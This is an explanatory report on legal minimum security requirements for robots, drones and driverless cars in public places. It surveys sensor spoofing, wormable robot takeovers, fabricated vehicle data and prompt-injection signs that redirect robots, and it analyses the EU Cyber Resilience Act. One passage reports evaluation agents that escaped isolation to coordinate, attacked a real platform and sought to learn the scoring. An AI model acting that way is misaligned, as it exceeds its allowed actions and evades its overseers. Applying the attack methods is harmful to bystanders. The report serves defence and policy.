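# Minimum security requirements in law for autonomous systems in public places

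## What does it mean to secure an autonomous system in a public place?

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings, chooses actions with software and carries them out without a person directing each step. Examples include driverless cars, delivery robots, walking robots and many drones, which now work in streets and parks among people who did not buy them. Safety engineers ask what happens when such a machine breaks down or misjudges a kerb. Security is narrower and concerns deliberate attempts to make the machine go wrong. Queen's University Belfast's *Study of research and guidance on the cyber security of AI* makes the same distinction, counting only risks with "a malicious intent and a willing attacker". It divides security in the traditional way, into confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody alters data or commands without permission) and availability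 (the system works when people need it). On a street, a failure of integrity or availability can injure someone.

The proposal for legal "minimum requirements on the techniques employed for the cybernetic control" of systems in public space comes from *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy, 2020), a paper on how to record and anticipate harms from AI. The suggestion is tentative and fills only a few sentences of a long paper that gives more room to deepfakes and disinformation. But it rightly focuses on protecting the control of a moving machine, which involves much more than protecting the data stored on it.

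### One robot and its control loop

A hypothetical delivery robot, knee-high and six-wheeled, carries groceries along a sidewalk at walking pace. It has cameras, a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), ultrasonic sensors for close obstacles and a satellite positioning receiver. A perception model, a neural network trained on labelled images, turns the camera images into a list of objects, such as pedestrians, dogs and bollards, with their positions. A planner picks a path and a speed. The motors move the robot, and the sensors measure the changed scene. This cycle of sensing, deciding and acting is called the control loop, and it repeats many times a second.

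Engineers often draw the loop as "sense, plan, act". Curran, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline*, find this drawing too simple for security work because it hides parts that an attacker can reach. They add the surroundings at both ends of the loop and, between the sensors and the planner, the middleware, which is the software that carries messages among components and decides which task runs next. Their survey covers driverless cars, but the robot has the same parts on a smaller scale.

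An attacker can start with the sensors. Curran and colleagues call an attack direct when it sends a false signal into the sensor. Researchers have used lasers to make a lidar miss real objects or detect objects that were not there, and they have disrupted cameras with infrared light and with sound. In an indirect attack, the sensor works correctly, but the attacker changes the scene in front of it with marks on the pavement, an image projected on a wall, or patterned clothing. The robot's camera would record the scene accurately, but the perception model would identify a clear path where a person is standing.

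The middleware and the planner are ordinary software, with the usual weaknesses. Suppose the program that plays the robot's greeting is also allowed to send messages to the motors, which it doesn't need to do. Anyone who takes over that program can then drive the robot. Curran and colleagues describe AVGuardian, a tool that finds and removes such excess permissions in driving software. They also describe an attack in which malicious code altered sensor data as it passed through Apollo 7.0, an open-source driving system, and caused emergency braking or collisions. Some tasks in the loop also have hard deadlines, meaning that a late result can be catastrophic, so an attacker who only slows the robot's computer may do as much damage as one who feeds it false data.

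A slower loop, called supervisory control, runs around this fast one and lets people or a fleet server monitor, command, stop and update the machine. Our robot reports its position to the server. A remote operator oversees a dozen robots, steers one across an awkward junction when its planner fails, and can send any of them a stop command. At night the server sends over-the-air updates. An attacker might steal the operator's password, forge a command, block the stop signal or tamper with an update before the robots install it.

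The two loops differ mainly in scale. A pattern on a wall affects the robots that pass it, while an attacker who controls the server could reach every robot in the fleet within minutes. Cutting the connection to the server would not solve the problem, because the same connection carries repairs and the stop command. The maker has to decide at the design stage what the robot does when it loses the connection (carry on, pull over, or stop where it is), and this is a security decision too.

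### Flaws in code and weaknesses in models

*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), the report of an expert workshop held by Georgetown and Stanford universities, defines a vulnerability broadly as conditions or behaviours that let someone violate a security policy, including a policy that nobody wrote down. For the robot, one such policy is that only the operator may drive it. If the robot obeys any correctly formatted driving command without checking who sent it, the missing check is a vulnerability. An exploit is the means of using the vulnerability, here a forged command. A patch is a change that closes the gap, such as a new version of the software that rejects commands lacking the operator's digital signature. Once a robot has installed the patch, that forgery no longer works on it, provided the patch contains no mistake.

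Suppose someone prints a pattern on a coat, and the perception model labels the person wearing it as a litter bin. The coat is an adversarial example, an input altered so that a learned model misreads it. Adding a missing line of code won't fix the error, because it comes from the model's millions of learned numerical settings and the images used to train it. The maker can instead use adversarial training, which means photographing the coat from many angles, adding the pictures to the training set with the right label, and retraining the model before sending it to the fleet. Curran and colleagues report that this makes a model much stronger against known attacks but may make it perform slightly worse in normal conditions. A different pattern may still fool the model. They write that defences for perception rarely come with a proof that they work, and that a new attack tends to follow each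 new defence.

Musser and colleagues note that fixing a weakness in a model may require expensive retraining, may make the model worse at its ordinary job, or may be impossible. They therefore expect developers to leave systems with known weaknesses running more often than they would with conventional software, and to focus on limiting the damage. One way to do this is to use several types of sensor and check for contradictions among them, as Aliman and colleagues recommend. If the camera model classifies an object as a litter bin but the lidar shows that it has just moved two metres, the planner should brake, so that the camera model's uncorrected error doesn't determine how the robot moves.

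It can be hard to say what counts as an attack. Musser and colleagues give the example of sunglasses, which make a face harder for a recognition system to identify but which people wear for ordinary reasons. A forged driving command is clearly an attack. A legal duty to remove every known vulnerability makes sense when a vehicle fails to check the signature on its commands, but it is close to meaningless when something a person wears can confuse a recognition system. A duty only to reduce risk could let a maker leave out the signature check. Any minimum requirement has to deal with both kinds of vulnerability.

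Despite the number of published attacks, it is unclear how much these model weaknesses matter on real streets. In 2023 Musser and colleagues found that most attacks on machine learning had taken place in research settings, with some evidence of attacks by real hackers. Curran and colleagues complain that many researchers show that a model mislabels something but never check whether the vehicle then does anything dangerous. A robot that misreads a coat for a tenth of a second may recover on the next cycle of the loop.

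Some researchers have also tried to show that perfect security is impossible in principle. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) derives limits on how robust the security of AI systems built on large language models can be by extending Gödel's incompleteness theorem, the result that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Such limits are a reason to distrust anyone who sells a guarantee of security. But regulators need to estimate how often a given attack on a given robot would succeed, and the limits don't help with that.

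Adversarial testing is the usual way to get one. People or programs try to make the machine fail as an attacker would. To test our robot, they would forge commands, shine light into its lidar and walk past it in unusual coats. MIT's *3 Questions* (2025) describes a version of this for computer networks, in which programs imitate attackers so that defenders can find vulnerabilities before real attackers do. Aliman and colleagues point out that a test that finds no vulnerability does not show that none exists, and that a vulnerability testers do find may never interest an attacker.

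### Ashby's law and the one-time certificate

The word "cybernetic" in the proposal means control by feedback. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature, compares it with a target, switches the heating on or off and measures again. The robot's two loops work the same way but have far more to measure. In the 1950s the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, formulated a limit on all such controllers, the law of requisite variety. It states that a controller needs enough different responses to match the different disturbances it meets. Ashby's short version, quoted in *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment* (Aliman and Kester, 2019), is "only variety can destroy variety", where "variety" means the number of distinguishable possibilities.

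Suppose the robot faces nine kinds of disturbance and has three responses: brake, steer around, or hand over to the remote operator. Suppose also that no single response turns two different disturbances into the same outcome. Then each response can produce a given outcome, such as "groceries delivered, nobody hurt", for at most one disturbance, so at most three of the nine disturbances can end that way. In general, D disturbances and R responses lead to at least D/R distinct outcomes. To reach the same good outcome whatever the disturbance, the robot needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances.

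The assumption only partly holds for real machines, because one response can handle several disturbances. Engineers value a safe stop highly because braking to a halt works for a child, a dog or a fallen branch. But stopping is not safe on tram tracks, and an attacker who can trigger stops at will can block a sidewalk with stationary robots. Besides adding responses, a city can reduce the number of disturbances by keeping robots off busy crossings.

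Aliman and Kester write about formulas that score how ethically acceptable an AI system's actions are, but their treatment of an attacker as a source of disturbances also fits the robot. Aliman and colleagues do not derive their legal proposal from Ashby's law, so connecting the two is an inference, though a fairly short one. An examiner who certifies a robot before sale compares its responses at that time with the disturbances the examiner knows about. This works tolerably well for rain and kerbs, since rain in five years will be much like rain now. But attackers can buy the certified robot, take it apart and look for a disturbance that the examiner left out. The set of disturbances (D) therefore grows after the sale, while the robot's set of responses (R) stays the same without updates.

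Aliman, Elands and colleagues (2020) reach the same conclusion by a different argument in *Error-Correction for AI Safety*. They argue that future attacks depend on the attackers' creativity, which nobody can predict, so precautions taken in advance need a mechanism that corrects errors once attacks occur. Defenders also invent new methods. A University of Edinburgh article quotes the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, which found that better understanding of how models work inside had advanced both attacks and defences "without a clear winner". With neither side clearly ahead, a system's security is poorly suited to permanent certification.

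The certified robot can also change, since after a year of updates it may run a different perception model from the one the examiner tested. Musser and colleagues note that when developers retrain a model continually, its weaknesses can come and go quickly, and a fix for one version may not work on the next. Examination before sale is still useful because an examiner can establish that the robot checks signatures, can receive patches, and behaves sensibly when the connection drops, and those properties should last. But the certificate should be reviewed again after the sale.

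### People who never chose the machine

A firm that buys a warehouse robot can negotiate over security, fence off the area, train its staff and shut the robot down. A woman walking past a delivery robot can do none of this. She has no contract with its maker or operator, so neither has promised her that it will be patched. She has no recognised way to switch it off, and thieves and pranksters could misuse an obvious off button. Nor can she tell from the outside whether the robot was patched this morning or has gone two years without a patch.

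An externality is a cost that falls on someone outside a deal. The grocer who hires the robots will pay for security that protects the groceries, and perhaps for some that protects the grocer's reputation. The price will reflect the passer-by's safety only as far as courts, insurers or city officials make it do so. This is the basic case for a minimum requirement, a duty that applies whatever the customer is willing to pay for. The better liability and the other alternatives already protect passers-by, the weaker this case is.

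Public places also make it easier for an attacker to reach the robot. Anyone may walk up to it, stand in front of it, follow it home or stick something on the wall beside its route, and most people who do so mean no harm. Some will have good reasons to confuse its cameras. Curran and colleagues warn that, without strict privacy rules, people may turn to clothing designed to defeat the sensors of passing vehicles, which raises the risk of an accident. Aliman and colleagues, in another part of the paper that proposes the minimum requirements, recommend such clothing as protection against surveillance. The wearer has no malicious intent, so this is not a security problem under the Belfast definition. The robot must still avoid hitting the wearer, and responsibility for that belongs more naturally to the maker than to the pedestrian.

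### Who would owe what

Four parties could carry legal duties, and each controls something that the others do not. The maker designs the robot, writes or commissions most of its software and is usually the only one who can retrain the perception model. A component supplier may have made the lidar or the communication chip, and the maker may be unable to repair a flaw inside that part. The operator runs the fleet and decides when the robots install a patch, who holds the passwords and whether to keep a robot with a known weakness on the street. The city controls the sidewalk and can attach conditions to a permit or withdraw it, but few cities employ people who could judge a perception model. A duty placed on the wrong party achieves little. For example, fixing a flaw in the maker's software requires the maker to write a patch and the operator to install it, so a duty on only one of them can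 leave the flaw in place.

Three duties are under discussion:

- **Patching:** makers would have to remove or reduce the vulnerabilities they learn of and supply patches throughout a fixed support period, and operators would have to install them.
- **Adversarial testing:** makers would have to let skilled people or programs attack the machine before sale and after major changes, and would have to act on the results.
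- **Work with outside researchers:** makers would have to accept reports of flaws from people who look for them in good faith, answer within a set time, and allow publication once a fix exists or an agreed period has passed.

Aliman and colleagues combine the patching and research duties into a single obligation to integrate regular security patches developed with researchers and "white hats", hackers who look for flaws so that they can be fixed. Their paper presents testing as a programme for researchers, and making it a legal duty would go a step further. They made the proposal because they feared that an attacker might build one autonomous machine to make another fail.

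## How can one machine be turned against another?

Building a machine to attack others would be expensive, and most published research concerns attackers who use one already on the street. They might take over one robot and spread the takeover to nearby robots, make one vehicle send false information to others, or put something in a machine's view that changes what it does. AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, could also do the skilled work of finding flaws for the attacker. Researchers have shown some of these attacks on real robots and have only simulated others.

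### Takeovers that spread

A flaw is wormable when one compromised machine can use it to compromise others without human help. The best-known example in robotics is UniPwn, which the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published in September 2025. It affected the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1, all made by the Chinese company Unitree. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), the flaw was in the feature that lets an owner set up a new robot by sending it a Wi-Fi network's name and password over Bluetooth.

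Several design faults together made this attack possible. Unitree had written fixed encryption keys into the robots' software, so the keys protected nothing once Makris had published them. The robot used the same keys to check who was sending the message, so anyone who had them could pass the check. It then handed the network name and password to a program with full administrative rights, without checking whether the text contained commands. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a disclosure by a group of security researchers, notes that proper authentication would have blocked this attack. Authorised users would still have had far more power over the robot than setting up Wi-Fi requires.

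The attack was wormable because it needed neither an internet connection nor a person to click on anything. An infected robot could search for other Unitree robots within Bluetooth range and send them the same message. The US government's National Vulnerability Database records in *CVE-2025-35027* that Unitree's robots share a code base, so the attack could spread between different models.

The attacker gained full control of the robot's computer. The researchers' published demonstration only rebooted a robot, but Makris told IEEE Spectrum that an attacker could also plant a hidden program that copies out data and stops the robot from accepting new firmware (its built-in software). A robot infected before a patch arrives might therefore never install it, which matters for any duty to patch.

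Such an attack can spread beyond one building despite Bluetooth's short range, because the robots can walk. AHA! describes an attacker who seizes a robot sent into a hostage situation or a bomb disposal and walks it towards other robots, taking control of each one as it comes within range. Makris was worried that police in Nottinghamshire, England, had begun testing a Go2.

Chinese researchers went further than the UniPwn demonstration by showing an actual spread from one robot to another at GEEKCon, a hacking competition in Shanghai. OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* reports that the hijacked robot infected the second by short-range wireless, although the second was offline. A hijacked robot can also be physically dangerous. Yicai Global's *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* reports that a researcher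 from the security firm Darknavy took control of a Unitree humanoid in about a minute. The robot stopped responding to its controller and rushed at the outlet's reporter, swinging its fist.

In August 2026 Olivier Laflamme published a different way into the G1 EDU, a version of the humanoid that Unitree lists as a separate model. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that the robot would begin a Bluetooth exchange with a device that had never paired with it. The robot stored its secret key in encrypted form. Only Unitree's cloud service could decrypt the key, but it did so for anyone with a Unitree account, without checking whether they owned the robot. The key gave access to the Wi-Fi setup software, where a memory error let Laflamme take over the computer that controls the robot's legs.

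*Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) quotes Laflamme on what an attacker could then do, including spying through the robot's cameras and microphones, making it speak, tampering with its perception and movement software, and switching off collision detection. The robot weighs about 90 pounds (41 kilograms), so losing collision detection in a crowd is a serious risk.

Laflamme called this flaw wormable too, but tested the spread on only two robots in one room. Nobody knows how far it would have spread in a building with dozens. Unlike UniPwn, the attack depended on Unitree's cloud, so Unitree was able to break Laflamme's demonstration in July 2026 by adding the missing ownership check, without changing the robots. The faults inside the robots took longer to fix. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that Unitree released firmware in September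 that is said to block the attack, though Laflamme has not tested it.

An attacker can also use one machine to reach another through a cloud service, however far apart the two are. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes a researcher who extracted a digital certificate from one Shark robot vacuum and used it to command a second. He owned both, but the certificate's permissions covered other Shark vacuums in the same region of the cloud provider's network. In 24 hours he saw about 674,000 machines there that gave the kind of reply associated with the command feature. SharkNinja, the manufacturer, has fixed the fault on its servers. A fleet of sidewalk delivery robots would have the same problem if each robot carried a certificate with overly broad permissions.

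Other flaws expose a robot's supervisory control but don't let an attack spread to other machines. Spain's cybersecurity agency warned of one in the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use. An attacker on the local network could cut off the real operator and keep them from regaining control.

Robots often have the kind of flaw a worm needs. In December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, published a database with 255 records of flaws specific to robots. By the group's count, an attacker could exploit 167 of them over a network without a login or any action by the user. The count does not measure whether an infected robot could then attack another, which a worm also requires. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) rates a flaw in the Go2 at 9.4 out of 10 for severity, but no attack was known to have used it when OffSeq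 listed it in October. So far, the evidence of one robot infecting another comes from demonstrations with pairs of robots, and none of these sources reports a case in the field.

### What a mass takeover could do to a city

An attacker who takes over machines can do harm just by stopping them. In *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019) simulated what would happen to traffic in Manhattan if an attacker disabled many connected cars at once. They did not specify how the attacker gained access to the cars.

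Their answer rests on geometry. Take a road of length L with n disabled cars in each of its ℓ lanes, scattered at random. Two disabled cars in neighbouring lanes leave no room for a third to squeeze between them if they are less than a distance s apart. The simulation sets s at 14 metres, twice the space that one car occupies in dense traffic. The chance that a given pair is this close is

q = (s/L)(2 − s/L).

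To block the whole road, one disabled car in every lane must be close to the next, which has a probability of q^(ℓ−1) for any given set of cars. There are n^ℓ ways to pick one car from each lane, so the chance that at least one set blocks the road is

P = 1 − (1 − q^(ℓ−1))^(n^ℓ).

On one kilometre of a two-lane road with six disabled cars in each lane, q is about 0.028 and there are 36 pairs, so P is about 64%. Six cars per kilometre of lane is less than 5% of the traffic in a bumper-to-bumper jam. Adding a third lane with the same density of disabled cars lowers P to about 15%, because three cars must line up. The formula closely matched the team's traffic simulations and also held when they drew the positions of the disabled cars from recordings of real drivers.

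Vivek and colleagues then applied the formula to every street on a map of Manhattan. At about 13 disabled cars per kilometre of lane, the street network broke into separate pieces, and many places lost their route to a hospital or fire station. That is about 30% of the vehicles in moderate traffic. The four largest carmakers each accounted for around 10% of the vehicles registered in New York State. The team estimated that disabling all of one maker's cars at rush hour would have a more than 40% chance of breaking up the street network, and that disabling two makers' cars would have a more than 95% chance.

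These numbers describe ordinary connected cars that all stop at the same moment and stay there. An attacker who controlled a few hundred driverless taxis could not divide Manhattan in this way. With 2,500 disabled cars or fewer, more than 95% of the streets stayed open in the simulation, but in one run 2,500 cars blocked over 70% of the roads in the neighbourhood just south of Central Park. Nobody has seen an attack of this kind, so the model can't be checked against a real one.

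The simulation also suggests that dividing a city's connected cars among 20 separate networks could limit an attack without any patching. An attacker who broke into one network would reach only 5% of the cars, and the chance of splitting the city would fall below 10%. The separation would give much less protection if cars on different networks shared a flaw, as Unitree's models did.

### False information between cooperating machines

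Vehicles can detect objects beyond the view of their own sensors by sharing sensor data. A car waiting behind a lorry could detect an approaching cyclist using data from a car on the other side. Engineers call this collaborative perception. Each vehicle merges data from others with its own before identifying what is on the road. In other schemes, vehicles send simpler messages that report only their position and speed, or warn of hard braking ahead.

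The usual protection is a digital signature, which shows that a message came from a registered vehicle and that nobody altered it on the way. It doesn't show that the message is true. An attacker who controls one registered car, perhaps their own, can feed false data into its software before the car signs the message, and the signature will still be valid.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, tested how much a single such car could do. They ran 300 simulated scenarios for each goal, with three to five connected cars, one of them the attacker and one the victim. The attacker tried either to make the victim detect a car that was not there or to hide one that was. The results depended on what the vehicles shared:

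| What the vehicles share | Success in adding a fake car | Success in hiding a real car |
|---|---|---|
| Raw lidar measurements | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Partly processed data from inside the perception model | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Finished lists of detected objects | 98.7% | 0.3% |

Attackers almost never managed to hide a car when vehicles shared finished lists of detected objects, because any honest car that could see the hidden one would add it back to the combined list. With the other two methods, the attacker's data is mixed with everyone else's before the model identifies objects. The test for success was fairly generous, since a fake car counted if the victim detected anything that overlapped the chosen spot.

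The team also recorded data from three real cars at Mcity, a mock town for testing vehicles, and replayed it through Apollo, Baidu's driving software. In one case, the victim was turning right at a green light. The attacker, more than 30 metres away, made a phantom car appear in 76% of the frames over five seconds, and Apollo stopped to give way to it. In another, the victim was pulling out of a parking place while a car approached from behind. The attack hid that car for the first 45 frames and failed for the last five, but by then it was too late, and Apollo reported a collision in the replay, though no real cars crashed.

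As a defence, the same team had vehicles exchange maps of free and occupied areas and look for contradictions. This caught 91.5% of the attacks, with a false-alarm rate below 3%, provided at least one honest vehicle could see the spot in question.

That defence checks for large contradictions, which a later attack avoided. Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, left all the real cars in the scene but shifted the apparent position of one by up to half a metre per frame. A shift that small looks like ordinary measurement error. Repeated over many frames, it causes the victim's software to calculate that a neighbouring car is drifting into its lane, or that a car that is actually drifting in is moving away.

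In simulations where the victim reacted and the scene changed in response, the false drift caused needless braking in 75% of scenarios, while hiding a real approach raised the risk of collision in 40%. Existing defences detected fewer than 13% of the attacks. A new defence that concentrates on the objects nearest to the driving decision detected between 58% and 84%, with a 5% false-alarm rate. The attacker in these tests had the considerable advantage of knowing the perception model fully. That is realistic if all the cars run the same model, because the attacker can study the copy in their own car.

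False reports from vehicles can also disrupt traffic lights. In *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2018) examined I-SIG, a system sponsored by the US Department of Transportation that sets signal timings from the positions and speeds that vehicles report. In field tests in Arizona and California, it had cut total delay by 26.6%. In simulation, one parked car sending false reports raised the delay by as much as 68.1%, making it 23.4% higher than without the system.

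A single car had so much influence because the roadside computer was too slow to plan far ahead, so the last vehicle to arrive could determine the timing for everyone. A faster computer would fix this, but until about 95% of vehicles carry the necessary radio, the system has to estimate where the rest are from the reports it does receive, and an attacker can distort that estimate. The team filmed a real intersection for an hour, counted the traffic and simulated the attack with those numbers. In the simulated jam, 22% of vehicles took more than seven minutes to make a trip that normally took half a minute.

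Chen and colleagues knew the system's control logic in detail. Huang, Wong and colleagues (2020) studied the same system in *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks*, but assumed, more cautiously, that an attacker has to learn the logic by building an imitation of it. Keeping the logic secret would therefore slow an attacker but might not stop one.

An attacker may not need to control the car that sends the false report. In *GNSS Spoofing Threat for V2X communications* (2026), Jiménez, Arquero-Gallego and colleagues transmitted fake satellite-positioning signals to commercial radio units of the kind fitted in vehicles and beside roads. The signals imitated vehicles moving at 90, 145 and 200 km/h. The units accepted the false positions, and nothing in the system detected the deception. In traffic, a car with uncompromised software could broadcast a false position under its own valid signature.

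*Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) takes the step that Curran and colleagues found missing from much of this research. Its simulator models cars that receive altered position messages or forged emergency-braking warnings, react to them, and then send messages that reflect those reactions. A single false warning could therefore affect cars that never received it.

The evidence on false reports comes from simulations, recordings made at a test site and experiments on real radio units. None of the research teams attacked vehicles in ordinary traffic. Shared perception was still in road trials when Zhang, Jin and colleagues wrote in 2023, so attackers have had few targets.

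### Signs, speech and movement

The delivery robot described earlier would treat a handwritten note as part of its surroundings. Some newer robots decide what to do using a vision-language model, a neural network trained on images and text. Such a model can read the note and may follow instructions in it. Security researchers call it prompt injection when an attacker hides an instruction in material that the model was only supposed to look at.

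*CHAI* (2025) tested the idea on drones and on DriveLM, a driving model that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In one test, pedestrians were crossing the street while someone held up a sign that told the car to go on. The model still decided to stop. A second sign with different wording also failed. When the researchers changed only the second sign's colours, the model decided to proceed. The two failures suggest that these attacks are less reliable than a striking demonstration implies, although a colour change that a person would hardly notice reversed one of them.

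*Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) applied the same method to robots that pick up and move objects, using written notes placed in the robot's view. The attacker didn't need to break the robot's code or have access to its software or network. The researchers varied how precisely the robot's orders named the object, the destination and the rules, to see whether clearer orders made the robot harder to distract.

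A robot on the street should obey a sign that says the pavement is closed, so its maker should not have it ignore all text. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) found that one robot arm both ignored relevant text and obeyed irrelevant text. Asked to put a toy rabbit in a box, the arm ignored a handwritten warning that the paint was still wet. In another trial, it refused a legitimate task because a nearby artwork contained a phrase about stopping. A filter that judged whether the text was relevant to the task corrected both errors. Two cases are too few to show how the filter would handle text that an attacker wrote to look relevant.

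An attacker can use speech as well as writing. At the Black Hat USA security conference in August 2026, presenters demonstrated what they called "kinetic prompt injection" on a Unitree Go2. According to the headline of a Russian news report, *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* (Antipov, 2026), talking to the robot dog was enough to make it attack a person.

An attacker who misleads a robot's language model can also gain control of the whole machine. Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao write in the summary of a talk for the German hacker association Chaos Computer Club that they did this by using prompt injection on the AI agent in Unitree's robots. They also found a fault in the cloud service that let them take over any G1 robot connected to the internet. A maker who treats prompt injection as a quirk of the model may overlook that it can give an attacker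 access to the rest of the robot. The damage depends heavily on what the language model has permission to do, which is decided in ordinary software design.

In most of these experiments, people held or placed the signs, but a machine could do this instead. Many service robots have a screen or a loudspeaker, and an attacker who compromises a G1 can make it say anything. One robot could plausibly give orders to another this way, but none of these studies tested it.

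A machine can also mislead others by the way it moves. In 2026 Zhang and colleagues noted that their false-data attack carried no physical risk, unlike earlier attacks on driverless cars in which the attacker physically influences the victim. The risk of a crash probably discourages human drivers from swerving near a driverless car to make it brake, but it would not discourage someone who sends an unoccupied vehicle to do it. Such an attack is the closest match to what Aliman and colleagues feared, but there is less evidence for it than for written signs, which researchers have at least tried on real robots in laboratories.

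### AI agents as attackers

All the attacks above needed a skilled person to find the weakness. Laflamme spent about three months on the G1. If AI agents can do this work, more people will be able to attack robots, and the first attack on a new product will come sooner after its release.

The clearest evidence that agents can carry out an intrusion together comes from computer networks. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. The attack was real, but it did not happen in a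 public place and involved no robots.

Evidence about robots is more limited. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) reports both sophisticated defences and critical vulnerabilities in the G1's software and encryption. An AI agent built for security testing has since identified ways around the G1's authentication and prepared to exploit them. Preparing an attack is not the same as taking control of a robot, but it includes much of the work that takes human experts a long time.

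Agents are also getting better at finding the type of flaw that exposed the G1. Unitree's cloud service gave a robot's key to a stranger because its programmers had left out a check. Older automated tools often miss such logic errors because the software runs as written and doesn't crash. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that in December 2026 Anthropic's Claude models found 11 of 21 known bugs in existing software without hints. They also found new ones, including more than a hundred in one component of Linux, an operating system that many robots use. Makers can run the same models on their own code before they sell a robot, so they may have the advantage if they search before attackers do.

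An agent would also change how a takeover spreads. A worm like the one UniPwn made possible has one fixed method of attack, and it stops at the first robot that has the patch. An agent that controlled a compromised robot could examine the next machine for a different flaw. It could also use the robot to attack ordinary computers, as AHA! foresaw for robots infected through UniPwn. A robot that walks or rolls into a building brings its radios within range of equipment that is not connected to the internet. An agent skilled enough to exploit this would probably be too large to run on the robot's own computer, so it would have to control the robot over a network, and an operator who noticed the traffic could cut it off.

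## What does product law already require of robots, drones and other connected machines?

Many of the flaws in Unitree's robots came from missing basic protections, such as a check on who was sending a command. Product law can require these protections because makers must meet its conditions before selling a machine. The broadest such law is the Cyber Resilience Act, which the European Union adopted in October 2024. It contains a form of all three duties under discussion (patching, testing and work with outside researchers), but most of it will not apply until 11 December 2027. Until then, Europe relies on older and narrower rules.

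### Which machines the Cyber Resilience Act covers

The Act covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware or software whose intended or foreseeable use includes a data connection to a device or network. An indirect connection is enough, so even a robot whose only connection is Bluetooth qualifies.

Under the Act, a product can include software that runs elsewhere. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, guidance from the European Commission, the EU's executive, sets out three conditions for this: the processing happens at a distance, the product would lose one of its functions without it, and the maker designed the software or had it designed under its responsibility. Unitree's cloud service seems to meet all three, so its missing ownership check would count as a fault in the product. But if a grocery chain writes its own fleet server, the Act covers the robots and not the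 server that can steer or stop them.

The Commission published this guidance on 27 July 2026, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). It is more than 80 pages long and is not binding, but Jones Day expects the authorities to use it to interpret the Act consistently (*EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026).

Cars and lorries fall outside the Act because they have their own security rules. The Act also excludes medical devices, marine equipment and anything certified under EU aviation law. Most small drones fly without an aviation certificate, so the Act as worded applies to them. The Act exempts products developed or modified exclusively for defence or national security. The Vision 60 has both military and civilian users. A version built only for an army would be exempt, but one also sold to private guards would not.

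### What the maker must build

Makers must give a product "an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks". They have to assess those risks in writing, taking account of where people will use the product and for how long, and keep the assessment up to date. The Act then lists specific properties that the product must have where they are relevant. Among other things, it must:

- go on sale without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings
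- accept security updates
- keep out unauthorised users and protect commands and software from manipulation
- keep its essential functions available, even after an incident
- expose few points of attack and limit the damage from a successful one.

Unitree's Bluetooth setup feature used shared keys and had an unchecked route to full administrative rights. It would have failed several of these tests, so an examiner could have objected to it without any new theory of robot security.

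The Act's list of requirements does not mention learned models, and it is unclear how authorities will treat weaknesses in them. The Act defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could use effectively "under practical operational conditions". If a patterned coat fools a robot's perception model only in a laboratory, the maker can argue that the weakness isn't exploitable and sell the robot anyway. If the coat also fools the model on the street, the ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities seems to apply, even though retraining may not fully remove the weakness.

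The Act also covers passers-by less directly than users. Makers must consider how an incident could affect the health and safety of "users", and someone walking past a delivery robot is not a user. Passers-by come within the Act through its definition of cybersecurity, which is taken from an earlier regulation and includes protecting other people affected by an attack. National authorities can also protect them by requiring changes to a product or ordering a recall if it complies with every rule but still presents a significant cybersecurity risk and endangers people.

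### Patches, tests and reports from researchers

The maker's duties continue after the sale. The maker must keep a list of the product's software components, test its security regularly, and fix vulnerabilities "without delay". Security updates must be free unless the maker and a business customer agree otherwise for a tailor-made product. Where technically feasible, the maker must supply them separately from updates that add features, so an operator can fix a vulnerability without changing how its robots behave.

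These duties last for the support period. The maker sets its length to match how long people can be expected to use the product, with a minimum of five years unless the expected use is shorter. For example, a delivery robot sold in March 2028 with an expected life of eight years should receive patches until March 2036. Buyers must be able to see the month and year support ends. Each update must stay available for at least ten years after its release, or for the rest of the support period if that is longer.

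A maker is still responsible for flaws in the parts it buys. When it finds a flaw in a lidar or a communication chip, it must report it to the supplier and also deal with it in its own product. If it develops a fix, it must share the relevant code or documentation. This is demanding for a small robot maker that cannot inspect the inside of the part, but it gives the maker a reason to ask about patches before choosing a supplier.

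The maker must publish a contact address where outside researchers can report flaws. It must also follow a policy on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, under which researchers report flaws privately and publish them later. Once a fix is available, the maker must disclose the flaw, its severity and how users can deal with it, though in justified cases it may wait until users have had a chance to install the fix. The Act sets no deadline for answering researchers and leaves most of the policy's content to the maker.

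### Who checks, and what a breach costs

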